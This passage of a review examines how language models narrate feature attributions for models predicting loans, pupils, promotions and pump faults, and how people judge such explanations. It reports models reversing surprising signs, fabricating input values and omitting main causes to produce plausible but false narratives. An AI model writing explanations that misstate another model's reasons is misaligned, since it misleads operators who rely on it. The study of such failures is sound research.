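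With the original tables, these models got 96% to almost 100% of the signs right. If they had copied the altered tables equally well, no more than about 4% of the signs should have returned to their original direction. The actual share was 15% to 18% for Mistral Large, 24% to 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and around 30% for GPT-4o and Llama 3. In the school data, the models most often restored the original sign for the number of courses a pupil had failed, a factor that is difficult to present as helping the pupil.

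A language model's sign accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many surprising attributions the test contains. GPT-4o matched about 98% of the signs on ordinary tables but contradicted almost a third of them on strange ones. A fault predictor trained on maintenance records may well have learned several odd patterns, like the one for hours since service, so its operators shouldn't expect the accuracy a language model achieves on an easier dataset.

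He and Martens found the same kind of error in a system that gives the language model feedback and lets it revise. For one pupil, the lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. Most such errors disappeared after feedback, but DeepSeek-V3.2's narratives still contained one after two revisions, even in a version of the system that explains how to correct each mistake.

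### Reasons that fit the decision

Sometimes the attribution contains no good argument for the decision. For a third of the Portuguese pupils, the three largest contributions all lowered the predicted risk of failing. This could happen because Van den Bulck and colleagues had set the thresholds to produce enough unfavourable decisions. A pupil with a 12% risk of failing would have to take remedial classes even if the main features all lowered that risk.

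A faithful narrative could have included that, since the prompt contained both the predicted risk and the threshold. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B instead presented favourable features as problems. They generated narratives telling pupils who had never failed a class that their record showed they had "faced challenges in the past".

In its narratives about the Saudi employees, GPT-4o-mini sometimes replaced a value in an employee's data with the most common value among employees accepted for promotion, then wrote a reason to match. For employees who had received job offers from other companies, it wrote that they had received few, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. A manager who had only the narrative would not notice the mistake unless they already knew about the offers.

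Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe one loan narrative that has most of these problems. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The explained model put the risk of default at 94%. The size of the loan made the largest contribution, +0.33, almost three times the next.

The explainer model was Phi-2, a small language model that can run on ordinary hardware. Its narrative blamed the applicant's age, income and venture plans, all of which had lowered the estimate, and never mentioned the size of the loan. The prompt had restricted the attribution to four contributions, and age wasn't one of them, so Phi-2 must have taken it from the applicant's profile. Pratama and Tseng think the text would pass a casual review. They also stress that one case can't show how often such failures happen.

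The paper attributes the reversals to Phi-2's general beliefs about credit, including the belief that a high income is good. Those beliefs explain how Phi-2 described the venture loan but not how it described the income, because believing that high incomes are good would have led it to describe this one correctly. The prompt also told Phi-2 that the applicant was in the high-risk band. All three reversals would be explained if Phi-2 treated every feature it named as a cause of that label.

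A general rule about income would work particularly badly for this system. Across 100 applicants, income raised the estimate in about half the cases and lowered it in the other half. Someone relying on common sense to explain its effect would get the direction wrong for many applicants, whichever direction they assumed.

A language model can also explain the correct answer when the explained model gave a wrong one. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025), in *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Llama the attributions for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In some cases where the classifier was wrong, Claude identified the review's true sentiment and explained that instead of the classifier's label.

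The original prompt hadn't stated the classifier's answer, which partly explains the mistake. But when the researchers told Claude the answer, it changed the sentence about the prediction and left the supporting reasons mostly unchanged. The researchers found this by reading outputs by hand, gave no error rates, and did not see the problem with ChatGPT or Llama. The problem would matter a great deal to an operator, who most needs an explanation when the classifier is wrong, because reasons for the correct answer hide whatever misled the classifier.

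### Equal treatment and unequal errors

In its explanations, GPT-4o-mini reversed the effect of having one to five years' experience for nearly everyone in that group, which included 53% of the women in the Saudi sample and 26% of the men. Largely as a result, it gave the correct sign for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The gap by age was about the same, with 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older employees.

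When Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled the younger employees as older, the accuracy of the narratives about them barely changed, from 34% to 32%. The error was therefore triggered by the employees' other feature values, rather than the age label, because those values were still typical of younger employees.

The same thing happened with the invented problems. All three main features were favourable for 44% of pupils in poor health but only 25% of those in good health, so the language models had to look for a reason more often in the first group. With health left out of the prompt, Ministral 14B got 56% of the signs right for pupils in poor health and 75% for the others, while Mistral Large got 83% and 92%.

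Leaving out the protected attributes therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it made one error more common. GPT-4o-mini fabricated the value for outside job offers in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt omitted the attributes, and in 6 of 38 when it included them. In women's narratives, 84% of values were correct without the attributes and 96% with them. It isn't clear why accuracy was lower without the attributes.

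Including the attributes can cause different errors. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28% of the narratives for pupils in poor health and in 2% of those for pupils in good health. Nearly half of the mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, even though the forest had no access to health data and the prompt included this fact. Labelling healthy pupils as having "bad health" raised the rate of mentions from 2% to 44%. Ministral 14B also got more signs wrong for younger employees when the prompt included their age.

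The study found 19 significant differences in faithfulness between groups or between prompt versions, but several of these are the same experience error measured in different ways. Six others have no clear cause. The main finding is still secure because the experience error is so regular and the swapped prompts rule out the most obvious alternative explanation.

An explainer model's errors could be more common for some groups of machines than others, as they can be for groups of people. If the model always describes a long gap since service as a danger, its errors will be concentrated at the sites that service their pumps least often. Average accuracy across the whole company would not show this.

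### Why such errors are easy to accept

A plausible but false explanation replaces something surprising and true with something the reader already believes. Readers may therefore prefer it to an accurate explanation, which distorts any evaluation that relies on their approval.

Suppose the attributions for a set of decisions contain 100 contributions. An engineer would expect the signs of 80 of them and be surprised by the other 20. The engineer cannot see the attributions and doubts only those of the language model's statements that sound wrong.

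| Explainer model | True statements | Statements the engineer doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports every sign correctly | 100 | 20 |
| Reverses 20 signs at random | 80 | 32, on average |
| Reverses the 20 surprising signs | 80 | 0 |

Random errors make a text less convincing because most of them turn an expected statement into a surprising one. They make 16 of the 80 expected signs surprising, and only 4 of the 20 surprising signs expected. The engineer would rightly prefer the faithful explainer model to the careless second one, but would like the third best, although it makes as many errors as the second.

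Real readers are less rigid than this engineer, and a good narrative can make a surprising fact acceptable, as Claude's did with the credit history. The errors in the Antwerp narratives were overwhelmingly in the direction that a reader without the attribution is least likely to question. Nobody rated those narratives, though, so the study doesn't show how convincing people found the false ones.

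Something similar happened when He and Martens added a critic to their system, a language model that read only the narrative and suggested ways to make it more coherent. The system initially flagged 30 of 100 narratives as unfaithful. After two rounds of corrections by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fell to 9 without the critic but only to 28 with it.

Most of the damage was to the order of importance, because the critic tended to group the favourable factors together, which reads well but changes their apparent rank. Sign accuracy still improved, because the narratives were also getting feedback on factual errors. However, the critic sometimes suggested reversing a feature's influence to agree with common sense. It was in much the same position as a person who rates a narrative without seeing the attribution, and its advice made the text smoother but less accurate.

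### What stronger models improve

These failures may come mostly from cheap or old language models, and the Antwerp results largely support that explanation for the wrong signs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed few signs, and neither it nor GPT-4.1 produced any of the 19 significant differences in faithfulness. Someone using GPT-4o-mini to explain employment decisions could remove most of the wrong signs by switching models.

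Privacy is a better reason not to switch than expense. At the listed price, 250 words from Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost only about a quarter of a cent, plus the cost of reading the prompt. But a bank or a plant may not want to send its data to an outside company, and the smaller models it can run on its own computers made the most errors.

Each narrative covers three features, so a sign accuracy of 98.6% means that up to 4% of the texts contain a reversed sign. For GPT-4.1, with a sign accuracy of 94.4%, up to 17% do. These errors also occur where the explanation would have told the reader something new.

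Models newer than these five may do better. In He and Martens's tests, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 97% to 98% of the signs right at the first attempt, with each model extracting the statements from its own texts. But the 2024 models that reversed so many flipped signs had also scored 96% or more on unaltered tables. Repeating the flipped-sign experiment on current models would be a better test of whether they have stopped correcting surprising attributions.

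### Rank, coverage, tone and advice

Accuracy improves less for ranks than for signs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 92.4% of ranks right, so if every rank error is a swap of two features, about one narrative in nine has the order wrong. GPT-4.1 got only 81% of ranks right for the Saudi employees.

When He and Martens raised the number of features in each narrative from four to eight, rank accuracy fell from 85–91% to 66–78%, depending on which model extracted the statements. Sign accuracy hardly changed. A wrong order matters most when the reader can act on only one or two reasons, as when an engineer has time for only one inspection.

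Strong models also differ in what they include. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 17 of the 34 significant differences in coverage that Van den Bulck and colleagues found. In 38% of its narratives for non-white law applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, it added that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate for them fell from 38% to 10%.

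The disclaimer was true, but it took up space in a text with a 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28% when it didn't. The law data had only three such features, so the average loss was less than half a feature per narrative. In a dataset with more features, a standard reassuring paragraph could displace more of them.

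The differences in tone were smaller. The researchers scored each narrative by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words and dividing by the sum of the two. GPT-4.1's narratives scored 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, so about 72% of the emotionally loaded words were positive for girls and 68% or 69% for boys. That gap is too small to notice in a single narrative. But relabelling the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36, so the label itself caused the difference.

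Leaving out the protected attributes removed most of these differences in coverage and tone. With the attributes omitted, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4.1 showed a significant difference between groups, but the samples of 100 people were too small to rule out modest differences.

None of these measures covers the advice in a narrative. The Antwerp prompt included an instruction to say what the person should do next. One of Claude's loan narratives, which scored 100% for values, signs and ranks, advised the applicant to shorten the loan from 48 months to about 18 and to consider borrowing less. This advice is in effect a prediction of the explained model's output on changed inputs. The forest's risk estimate was 70% and the limit was 25%, and Claude could not check whether a shorter loan would lower the estimate enough.

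Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested this problem with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The decisions came from written rules, such as those for public housing in the United States, rather than from trained models, so it was possible to check exactly whether acting on an explanation could change the result. In one case, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but the family would be refused again if it reduced its assets and reapplied.

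Arunkumar counted an explanation as successful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, the five strongest models succeeded in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest. When at least four independent reasons applied, the strongest models' average fell to 84%.

This measure is generous because it counts changes that the explanation never suggested. Arunkumar also had 13 models, most of them small, write directly to the person who was refused, and then applied their advice exactly as written. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

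These models had the complete rules in the prompt, which an explainer model working from an attribution never has. When Arunkumar removed the rules from the prompt of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the open models, its success rate fell from 97% to 58%.

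## Why people accept explanations that are false or empty

Van den Bulck and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge their false narratives, but a simple argument, based on what readers have to check a text against, suggests that readers would accept most of them.

### What a reader can compare the text with

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator can compare a narrative with the case and with what they already know about the subject.
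2. The operator can't compare it with the explained model's computation.
3. A rating can reflect only differences that the rater is able to notice.
4. Some false narratives fit the case and the operator's knowledge as well as true ones do, or better.
5. So the operator's rating can't separate these narratives from true ones. It tracks plausibility, and it tracks faithfulness only where the two happen to coincide.

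Most of the systems described so far hide the computation, but an operator can learn about a model in other ways. An engineer who has watched the pump scores for a year may have noticed that the predicted risk jumps after every service, and so could recognize that the wear narrative is false. A new operator or a survey participant who sees six examples could not.

The Antwerp errors suggest that many false narratives fit a decision as well as true ones do, since most of the wrong signs made the text fit the decision better.

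Ratings may still correlate with faithfulness. If a predictive model has learned the patterns that engineers know, most explanations that seem sensible to them will also be true. But no one can tell from the ratings when this stops being the case. Suppose an explainer model always says that the main factor works in the direction an engineer would expect, and the engineer approves every explanation. At first, 90% of the explanations are right about the direction. After the plant retrains the fault predictor on new records, only 60% are right, but the engineer still approves them all.

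### What experts notice

Experts may be harder to satisfy, because they know their equipment and notice when an explanation doesn't fit the case in front of them. This protects them against some errors but not others, as three false statements about the example pump show.

| False statement | What exposes it | Can an engineer at the pump tell? |
|---|---|---|
| "The pump is running at 90 degrees" | The gauge, which reads 70 | Yes |
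| "Strong vibration protects the bearings" | Knowledge of pumps | Yes |
| "The long gap since service raised the estimate" | The SHAP values, or another run of the model | No |

Expert reviewers are worth having just to catch errors like the misstated temperature. But expertise may make the reversed sign harder to catch, because someone who knows about worn seals will find the wear explanation more convincing.

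There is some evidence that people mark down surprising explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, cite a 2019 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that went against users' expectations made them think the model was less accurate. This reaction can be sensible, since a strange reason may expose a bad model, as the asthma rule did. But a low rating doesn't show whether the reader objected to the model or to the explanation. A team that uses ratings to improve its narratives could therefore remove the statements that exposed the problem.

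### Maintenance experts and a language model's reasons

Experts' ratings of maintenance advice show both the strength and the limits of their judgement. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions based on 118 rules that engineers wrote for equipment such as pumps, boilers and chillers. Each question describes the sensor conditions that triggered a rule, and the language model must usually pick the most likely cause or repair. The language model justifies its own answer, not another model's. The experts could also read the sensor conditions, so they could check more than the operator of a trained fault predictor could.

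Five domain experts rated 27 justifications by the language model Mistral Large from 0 to 10, considering whether each cited the right engineering principles and matched how a technician would think about the alarm. Most ratings were favourable. At a threshold of 8, about 85% of the experts agreed, although kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.22 to 0.28. De Silva and colleagues attribute much of that disagreement to one expert who rated differently from the rest.

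One pump justification got a 2. The alarm had gone off because the pressure was more than 4 psi from its target while the motor drive's output stayed at its daily average. Mistral Large interpreted the steady output as normal running and attributed the alarm to the pressure sensors. The expert recognised the steady output as the symptom, because the drive should have been changing speed to correct the pressure. Perhaps someone had left it in manual mode. This is the kind of error the objection describes. The expert caught it by knowing what the rule was for, but the patterns a trained model learns have no written purpose to check an explanation against.

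Another expert gave full marks to a justification about a chiller that was switched off but still drawing power. The expert liked the text's hint that a different answer might also fit, but said the hint may have been unintentional. Knowledgeable readers can supply reasoning that a text only hints at and then credit the text with it.

Mistral Large chose the right answer to 65.5% of the questions, or 63.2% if every type of equipment counts equally. With up to ten options instead of four, the figures fell to 36.5% and 41.1%. If the 27 justifications were typical, about nine of them were for wrong answers. The reported ratings don't separate these nine or so from the rest, so it isn't clear whether the experts rated them lower.

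Many practitioners would struggle to recognize a false explanation. Nine practitioners answered a sample of 40 questions and got 45% right on average. On 12 of the questions, none of them answered correctly. A technician who would have picked the wrong repair has little reason to doubt a fluent argument for it.

De Silva and colleagues also tested whether the conditions affect language models' answers at all. They swapped "greater than" and "less than" in the rules so that the original answer no longer followed, and added "None of the above" as the only correct choice.

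| Language model | Kept the original answer | Chose "None of the above" | Chose another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy on the unaltered questions, at 77.8%, but it was also the most likely of the three to keep an answer that no longer applied. The team later extended the test to eight models, and none chose "None of the above" more than 24% of the time. The test may be a little harsh, since recalibrating a sensor, for example, could be reasonable whether its reading is too low or too high. However, the researchers did check the altered questions by hand.

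Mistral Large, the model the experts approved of, wasn't one of the eight, so the results don't prove that it would have failed. They do show that the approval could have established little, because the experts read justifications only for unaltered rules. For those rules, a model that has only learned which repair usually goes with which alarm can write the same text as one that works from the conditions. Telling them apart requires changing the conditions and checking whether the answer changes too.

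### Explanations with no information in them

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no new information. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a placebic reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

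| Share who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The 33-point gap in the top row is the difference between 9 and 14 people out of 15. For the large favour, the placebic reason made no difference. A later study, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), also found that agreement depended on the kind of reason people heard, so they can't have been ignoring the content altogether.

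An operator dismissing a routine alert may likewise accept any reason, while one about to stop a production line will probably read more carefully. Careful reading helps more with empty explanations than with false ones. An attentive reader can see that "because I have to make copies" adds nothing, but cannot work out the SHAP values from the wear narrative.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested placebic explanations in software. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw explanations that mentioned calorie needs and the system's level of certainty.

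| | No explanation | Placebic | "Real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The fuller explanations did have some advantage, since six of the ten people who received them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three of the ten who received the placebic text. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues offer the numbers only as a description. The placebic text also wasn't quite empty, because it said that the recommended meal would give the best result.

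The study is especially relevant to faithfulness because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place. All ten people who read these explanations said they trusted the algorithm, and they had no way to tell from the screen that it didn't exist.

Shymanski and colleagues ran two larger experiments that also measured what people had learned. In one, an assistant recommended chess moves to online workers. Some of them read that a move was "the most advantageous", which they could have guessed (a placebic explanation). Others read what the move achieved, for example that it attacked the king and a rook at once (an informative explanation). The informative group scored higher on later puzzles without help. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the assistant, but the survey had only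 about 30 people per group, which is too few to conclude that the two kinds of explanation were equally satisfying.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, directly compared informative explanations, placebic explanations and no explanation in three groups totaling 189 people. Participants chose the age at which invented people should start claiming their US Social Security pension to get the most money over a lifetime. One placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, while the informative version was that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments. When participants later chose without help, they missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years after informative explanations, 3.1 after placebic ones and 2.9 after none.

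Satisfaction with the assistant was the same for both kinds of explanation, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. However, two of the three statements behind that score were about whether people had enjoyed the assistant or working with it. On a separate score, people rated the informative explanations as slightly more helpful. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers couldn't show that the scores were equal either. People who made smaller errors tended to report more help, with a correlation of about 0.32. Shymanski and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge explanations by how well they are doing. It could also mean that a specific question about help measures something that a question about satisfaction doesn't.

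Placebic explanations also didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did, so the copying-machine effect doesn't always appear. Confidence may be easier to raise than satisfaction. In a placebo test with LLM judges, Lukassen and colleagues traced a rise in confidence to the presence of a text rather than its content.

The participants in these experiments were mostly novices, and Shymanski and colleagues note that experts' ratings may be more informative. That is likely for placebic explanations, since an expert knows when a statement adds nothing. But experts' ratings may be no more informative when an explanation is false but is something an expert would expect to be true.

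Sometimes a plausible explanation makes people less willing to follow advice. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions. Fewer of those people followed the AI than in the group without explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuitions. Most people have opinions about pop songs, so the explanations may have given them something to disagree with. They were still comparing the text with their own views rather than with the model. Designers therefore can't assume that a convincing tone will persuade people.

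### Asking people to rate faithfulness

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked people directly about the faithfulness of FeatureSHAP, a tool that explains why a language model wrote a certain piece of code or summary. FeatureSHAP removes parts of the prompt, measures how much the output changes, and colours each part by its importance. Thirty-seven people, about 70% of them graduate students, saw six examples and gave faithfulness a median rating of 4 out of 5.

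Vitale and colleagues define faithfulness as matching the true influence of each part of the input. To measure it, they asked participants whether the most strongly coloured parts were also the most important to the output, and invited anyone who disagreed to propose a better order. But participants had no access to the model's computation, so they could judge only by deciding what ought to be important.

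Suppose a prompt contains five requirements and the language model ignores one of them. A faithful display would leave that requirement uncoloured. A developer who considers the requirement essential would disagree with the display and give it a low mark, even though it reveals a possible bug.

Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings reflect raters' perceptions rather than the model's actual behaviour. Another of their tests used no raters and is better evidence. They inserted irrelevant text into prompts and kept only the cases where the output stayed identical. On average, FeatureSHAP assigned the inserted text between 1% and 5% of the total importance, compared with 15% to 19% for random scores.

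Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a thesis at LUT University in Finland, tested whether people can tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. Eight participants judged 100 decisions about whether a post was hate speech. They saw each decision in four versions:

- the label from BERT, an older kind of language model used here as a classifier;
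- an explanation by a GPT model working on its own;
- an explanation by the GPT model when it also had BERT's label;
- an explanation by the GPT model when it also had SHAP scores for the words.

Participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Every version with an explanation scored higher than the bare label on all three scales. Adding the SHAP scores raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points. But the ratings barely correlated with Aziz's measure of actual faithfulness (below 0.03).

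This result supports the argument less directly than it appears to, because the measure came from HateXplain, a dataset in which human annotators marked the words that made them consider a post hateful. An explanation that matched those words would be plausible, but it may not be faithful, since the classifier may have relied on something else.

The near-zero correlation is also a problem for the argument. If ratings track plausibility, they should have risen at least a little when an explanation cited the words that other people had marked. The participants may have responded more to the fluency of the text than to its content, or they may have been tired, since each gave 1,200 ratings. With only eight participants, it is hard to tell.

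Another of Aziz's results, which doesn't depend on that measure, is that trust was 96% to 98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right. Participants could apparently have judged the posts for themselves, so they had some chance of noticing the errors. Some posts may have been borderline, but the result still suggests that people often don't make checks they could make. Language models can also write persuasive support for wrong answers, and Lukassen and colleagues cite studies in which such explanations sustained readers' trust.

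### Training on human preferences

If readers reward plausible text, training a language model on their preferences could make its explanations more plausible but less faithful. Aziz presents this as a cause of fluent but misleading explanations. The idea is reasonable, but Aziz's thesis didn't test it, and the other evidence is indirect.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. A common version assumes that the scores r are related to people's choices like this:

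P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Suppose raters compare the two pump narratives without access to the fault predictor, and 80% prefer the wear narrative, which is false. The formula scores it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than the true one. More raters would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error, because they would all lack the same information.

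This explanation of the errors in real narratives is conjecture. Few raters are likely to have compared explanations of fault predictors, so a habit of writing convincing text would have to carry over from other tasks. Developers can also reward accuracy where they can check it. The wear narrative has a simpler explanation. Language models first learn from ordinary text, which must contain far more warnings about neglected machines than praise for them, and a model could learn to expect wear from that text alone.

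Differences between models also count against a simple version of the theory that training on human preferences pushes models toward false but expected reasons. Developers commonly train chat models this way, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed far fewer signs than GPT-4o-mini in the Antwerp study. If preference training does have this effect, something else can largely overcome it.

The closest thing to an experiment on this pressure is a test by He and Martens, in which a critic's advice on coherence left more of the narratives unfaithful. But the test involved no training, and the critic was a language model rather than a person.

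A more direct test would compare the same language model before and after preference training. Researchers could give both versions the tables in which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had flipped every sign, and count how often each version changed a sign back to the expected one. A higher count after training would be good evidence that preference training is one of the causes.

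## What explanations do to operators' decisions

An operator can like an explanation and still decide no better for having read it. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers take cases whose right answers they know, give some people a model's advice alone, and give others the same advice with an explanation. How often people end up right depends on three shares:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

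Here p is the share of the advice that is correct, a is how often people follow correct advice, and r is how often they reject wrong advice and get the answer right themselves. For the engineer described earlier, who followed 64 of 80 correct recommendations and 16 of 20 wrong ones, accuracy is 0.68. If a persuasive explanation leads the engineer to follow 90% of both correct and wrong recommendations, instead of 80%, accuracy rises to 0.74, but the number of wrong recommendations followed also rises, from 16 to 18. An explanation can therefore increase both accuracy and overreliance without helping anyone recognise a mistake.

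### Fraud analysts and their risk scores

According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people accept more of a model's recommendations, whether correct or incorrect, and did not improve the joint performance of people and model. Amarasinghe and colleagues count this study among the experiments that used simplified tasks and participants without the relevant expertise. Practitioners doing their own jobs might make better use of explanations.

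Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts at an online merchant in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* The analysts approved or declined real card purchases, 200 in each condition without explanations and 300 with each explanation method. Later papers describe the outcome differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus's team attributed a significant rise in accuracy to the explanations, while Lukassen and colleagues write that LIME and SHAP led to lower accuracy than the raw data alone. Both could be right if the analysts were more accurate with explanations than with only the model's risk score, but most accurate with the raw data alone.

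The results were hard to apply to the analysts' normal work. Half of the purchases in the study were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the merchant's real data, and a wrong decision counted the same whether the order was cheap or expensive.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, 500 new purchases per condition and the real rate of fraud. They scored decisions by revenue lost, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a legitimate $100 purchase counted as $400 in revenue, because the customer may come back. Blocking it cost $80, and approving a fraudulent purchase of the same size cost $300.

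| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score with SHAP values | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score with random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
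| Score with irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it saved no detectable revenue because they caught no more fraud. Adding an explanation did not significantly change revenue, accuracy or the share of fraud caught. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree-based models, slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often when they had explanations.

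Operators reported less confidence and rated the information much lower when the display highlighted random features or irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a timestamp. But they decided about as well with these explanations as with the real ones.

The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations, so part of the slowdown may have come from learning to read the display. In interviews, they asked for explanations that pointed them to the relevant information and saved time. A short narrative might do that better than six coloured features, but this study included no prose explanations.

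### Five tests of narratives about energy forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues tested prose explanations in *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026). They again used the French household's weekly electricity use, with XGBoost forecasts and SHAP values for 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose texts had scored highest in the team's earlier study, each wrote a narrative for every week. The same two models then replaced the operator as judges, making 2,730 judgments across five experiments, with and without narratives.

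| What the judge had to do | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same, with a placebo as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| 3. Predict the forecast after inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Recognise normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
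| 5. Recognise corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the first experiment, the judges had to say whether the forecast had missed the true consumption by less than 5%, by 5% to 15%, by 15% to 30%, or by more. Judges who had the narrative along with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's average errors did no better than judges who had the same information without the narrative. Average confidence rose from 3.33 out of 5 with only the inputs and the forecast to 3.92 with everything, but most of the rise came from the other information. Adding the narrative raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not a significant difference (p = .62).

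This task may have been poorly suited to showing a benefit. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always chose that range would have scored 48%, higher than the score in any condition. SHAP values describe how a forecast came about, and there is little reason to expect them to show how wrong it is.

The second experiment repeated the task with a placebo, a narrative about a different week. Confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that any text raises confidence, whatever its content. The evidence for this is limited, because the rise was significant with the real narrative (p = .002) but narrowly missed significance with the placebo (p = .051), and the lack of a significant difference between the two doesn't prove that they work equally well.

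To measure simulatability in the third experiment, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked judges whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or about the same. In the fourth, judges studied five earlier weeks, including the true outcomes, and then estimated the error for a new week that came without a narrative. Judges did slightly better in both experiments when they had seen narratives, but neither gain was significant. A real benefit remains possible, since the data from the third experiment are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of a correct answer to more than double the odds.

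### False reassurance on unusual inputs

Only the fifth experiment found a clear effect on accuracy, which fell when judges read the narratives. The researchers corrupted the record of recent consumption, lowering it in cold weeks and raising it in warm ones, so that it no longer matched the season. They reran the forecasting model and SHAP on these out-of-distribution inputs and had the language models write new narratives. When asked whether each forecast was reliable, the judges flagged 30% of the corrupted weeks as unreliable without a narrative and 15% with one.

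The narratives could do this without containing any errors. SHAP explains whatever prediction the model makes from the inputs it receives, so the attributions were correct for the corrupted inputs, and the narratives described them accurately.

Suppose the vibration sensor on the example pump comes loose and reads 0 mm/s. The formula now gives 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.10. A faithful narrative would report a 10% risk and add that low vibration had lowered the risk by 10 percentage points. A running pump always vibrates, so the engineer might have noticed the zero in a column of readings, but the narrative presents it as a reason not to worry.

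However, the judges did not get worse at telling the two kinds of week apart. The narratives seem to have made them more willing to call any forecast reliable. With a narrative, the judges also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 1.7% of normal weeks instead of 5%. In the study's statistical model, a narrative cut the odds of a warning to about a third for both kinds of week, although the effect on normal weeks was not significant.

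A shift like this is easy to miss in an ordinary evaluation. If 5 in every 100 forecasts came from corrupted inputs, judges with these detection rates would be right about 92 forecasts without narratives and 94 with them, even though the narratives would halve the number of bad forecasts they caught.

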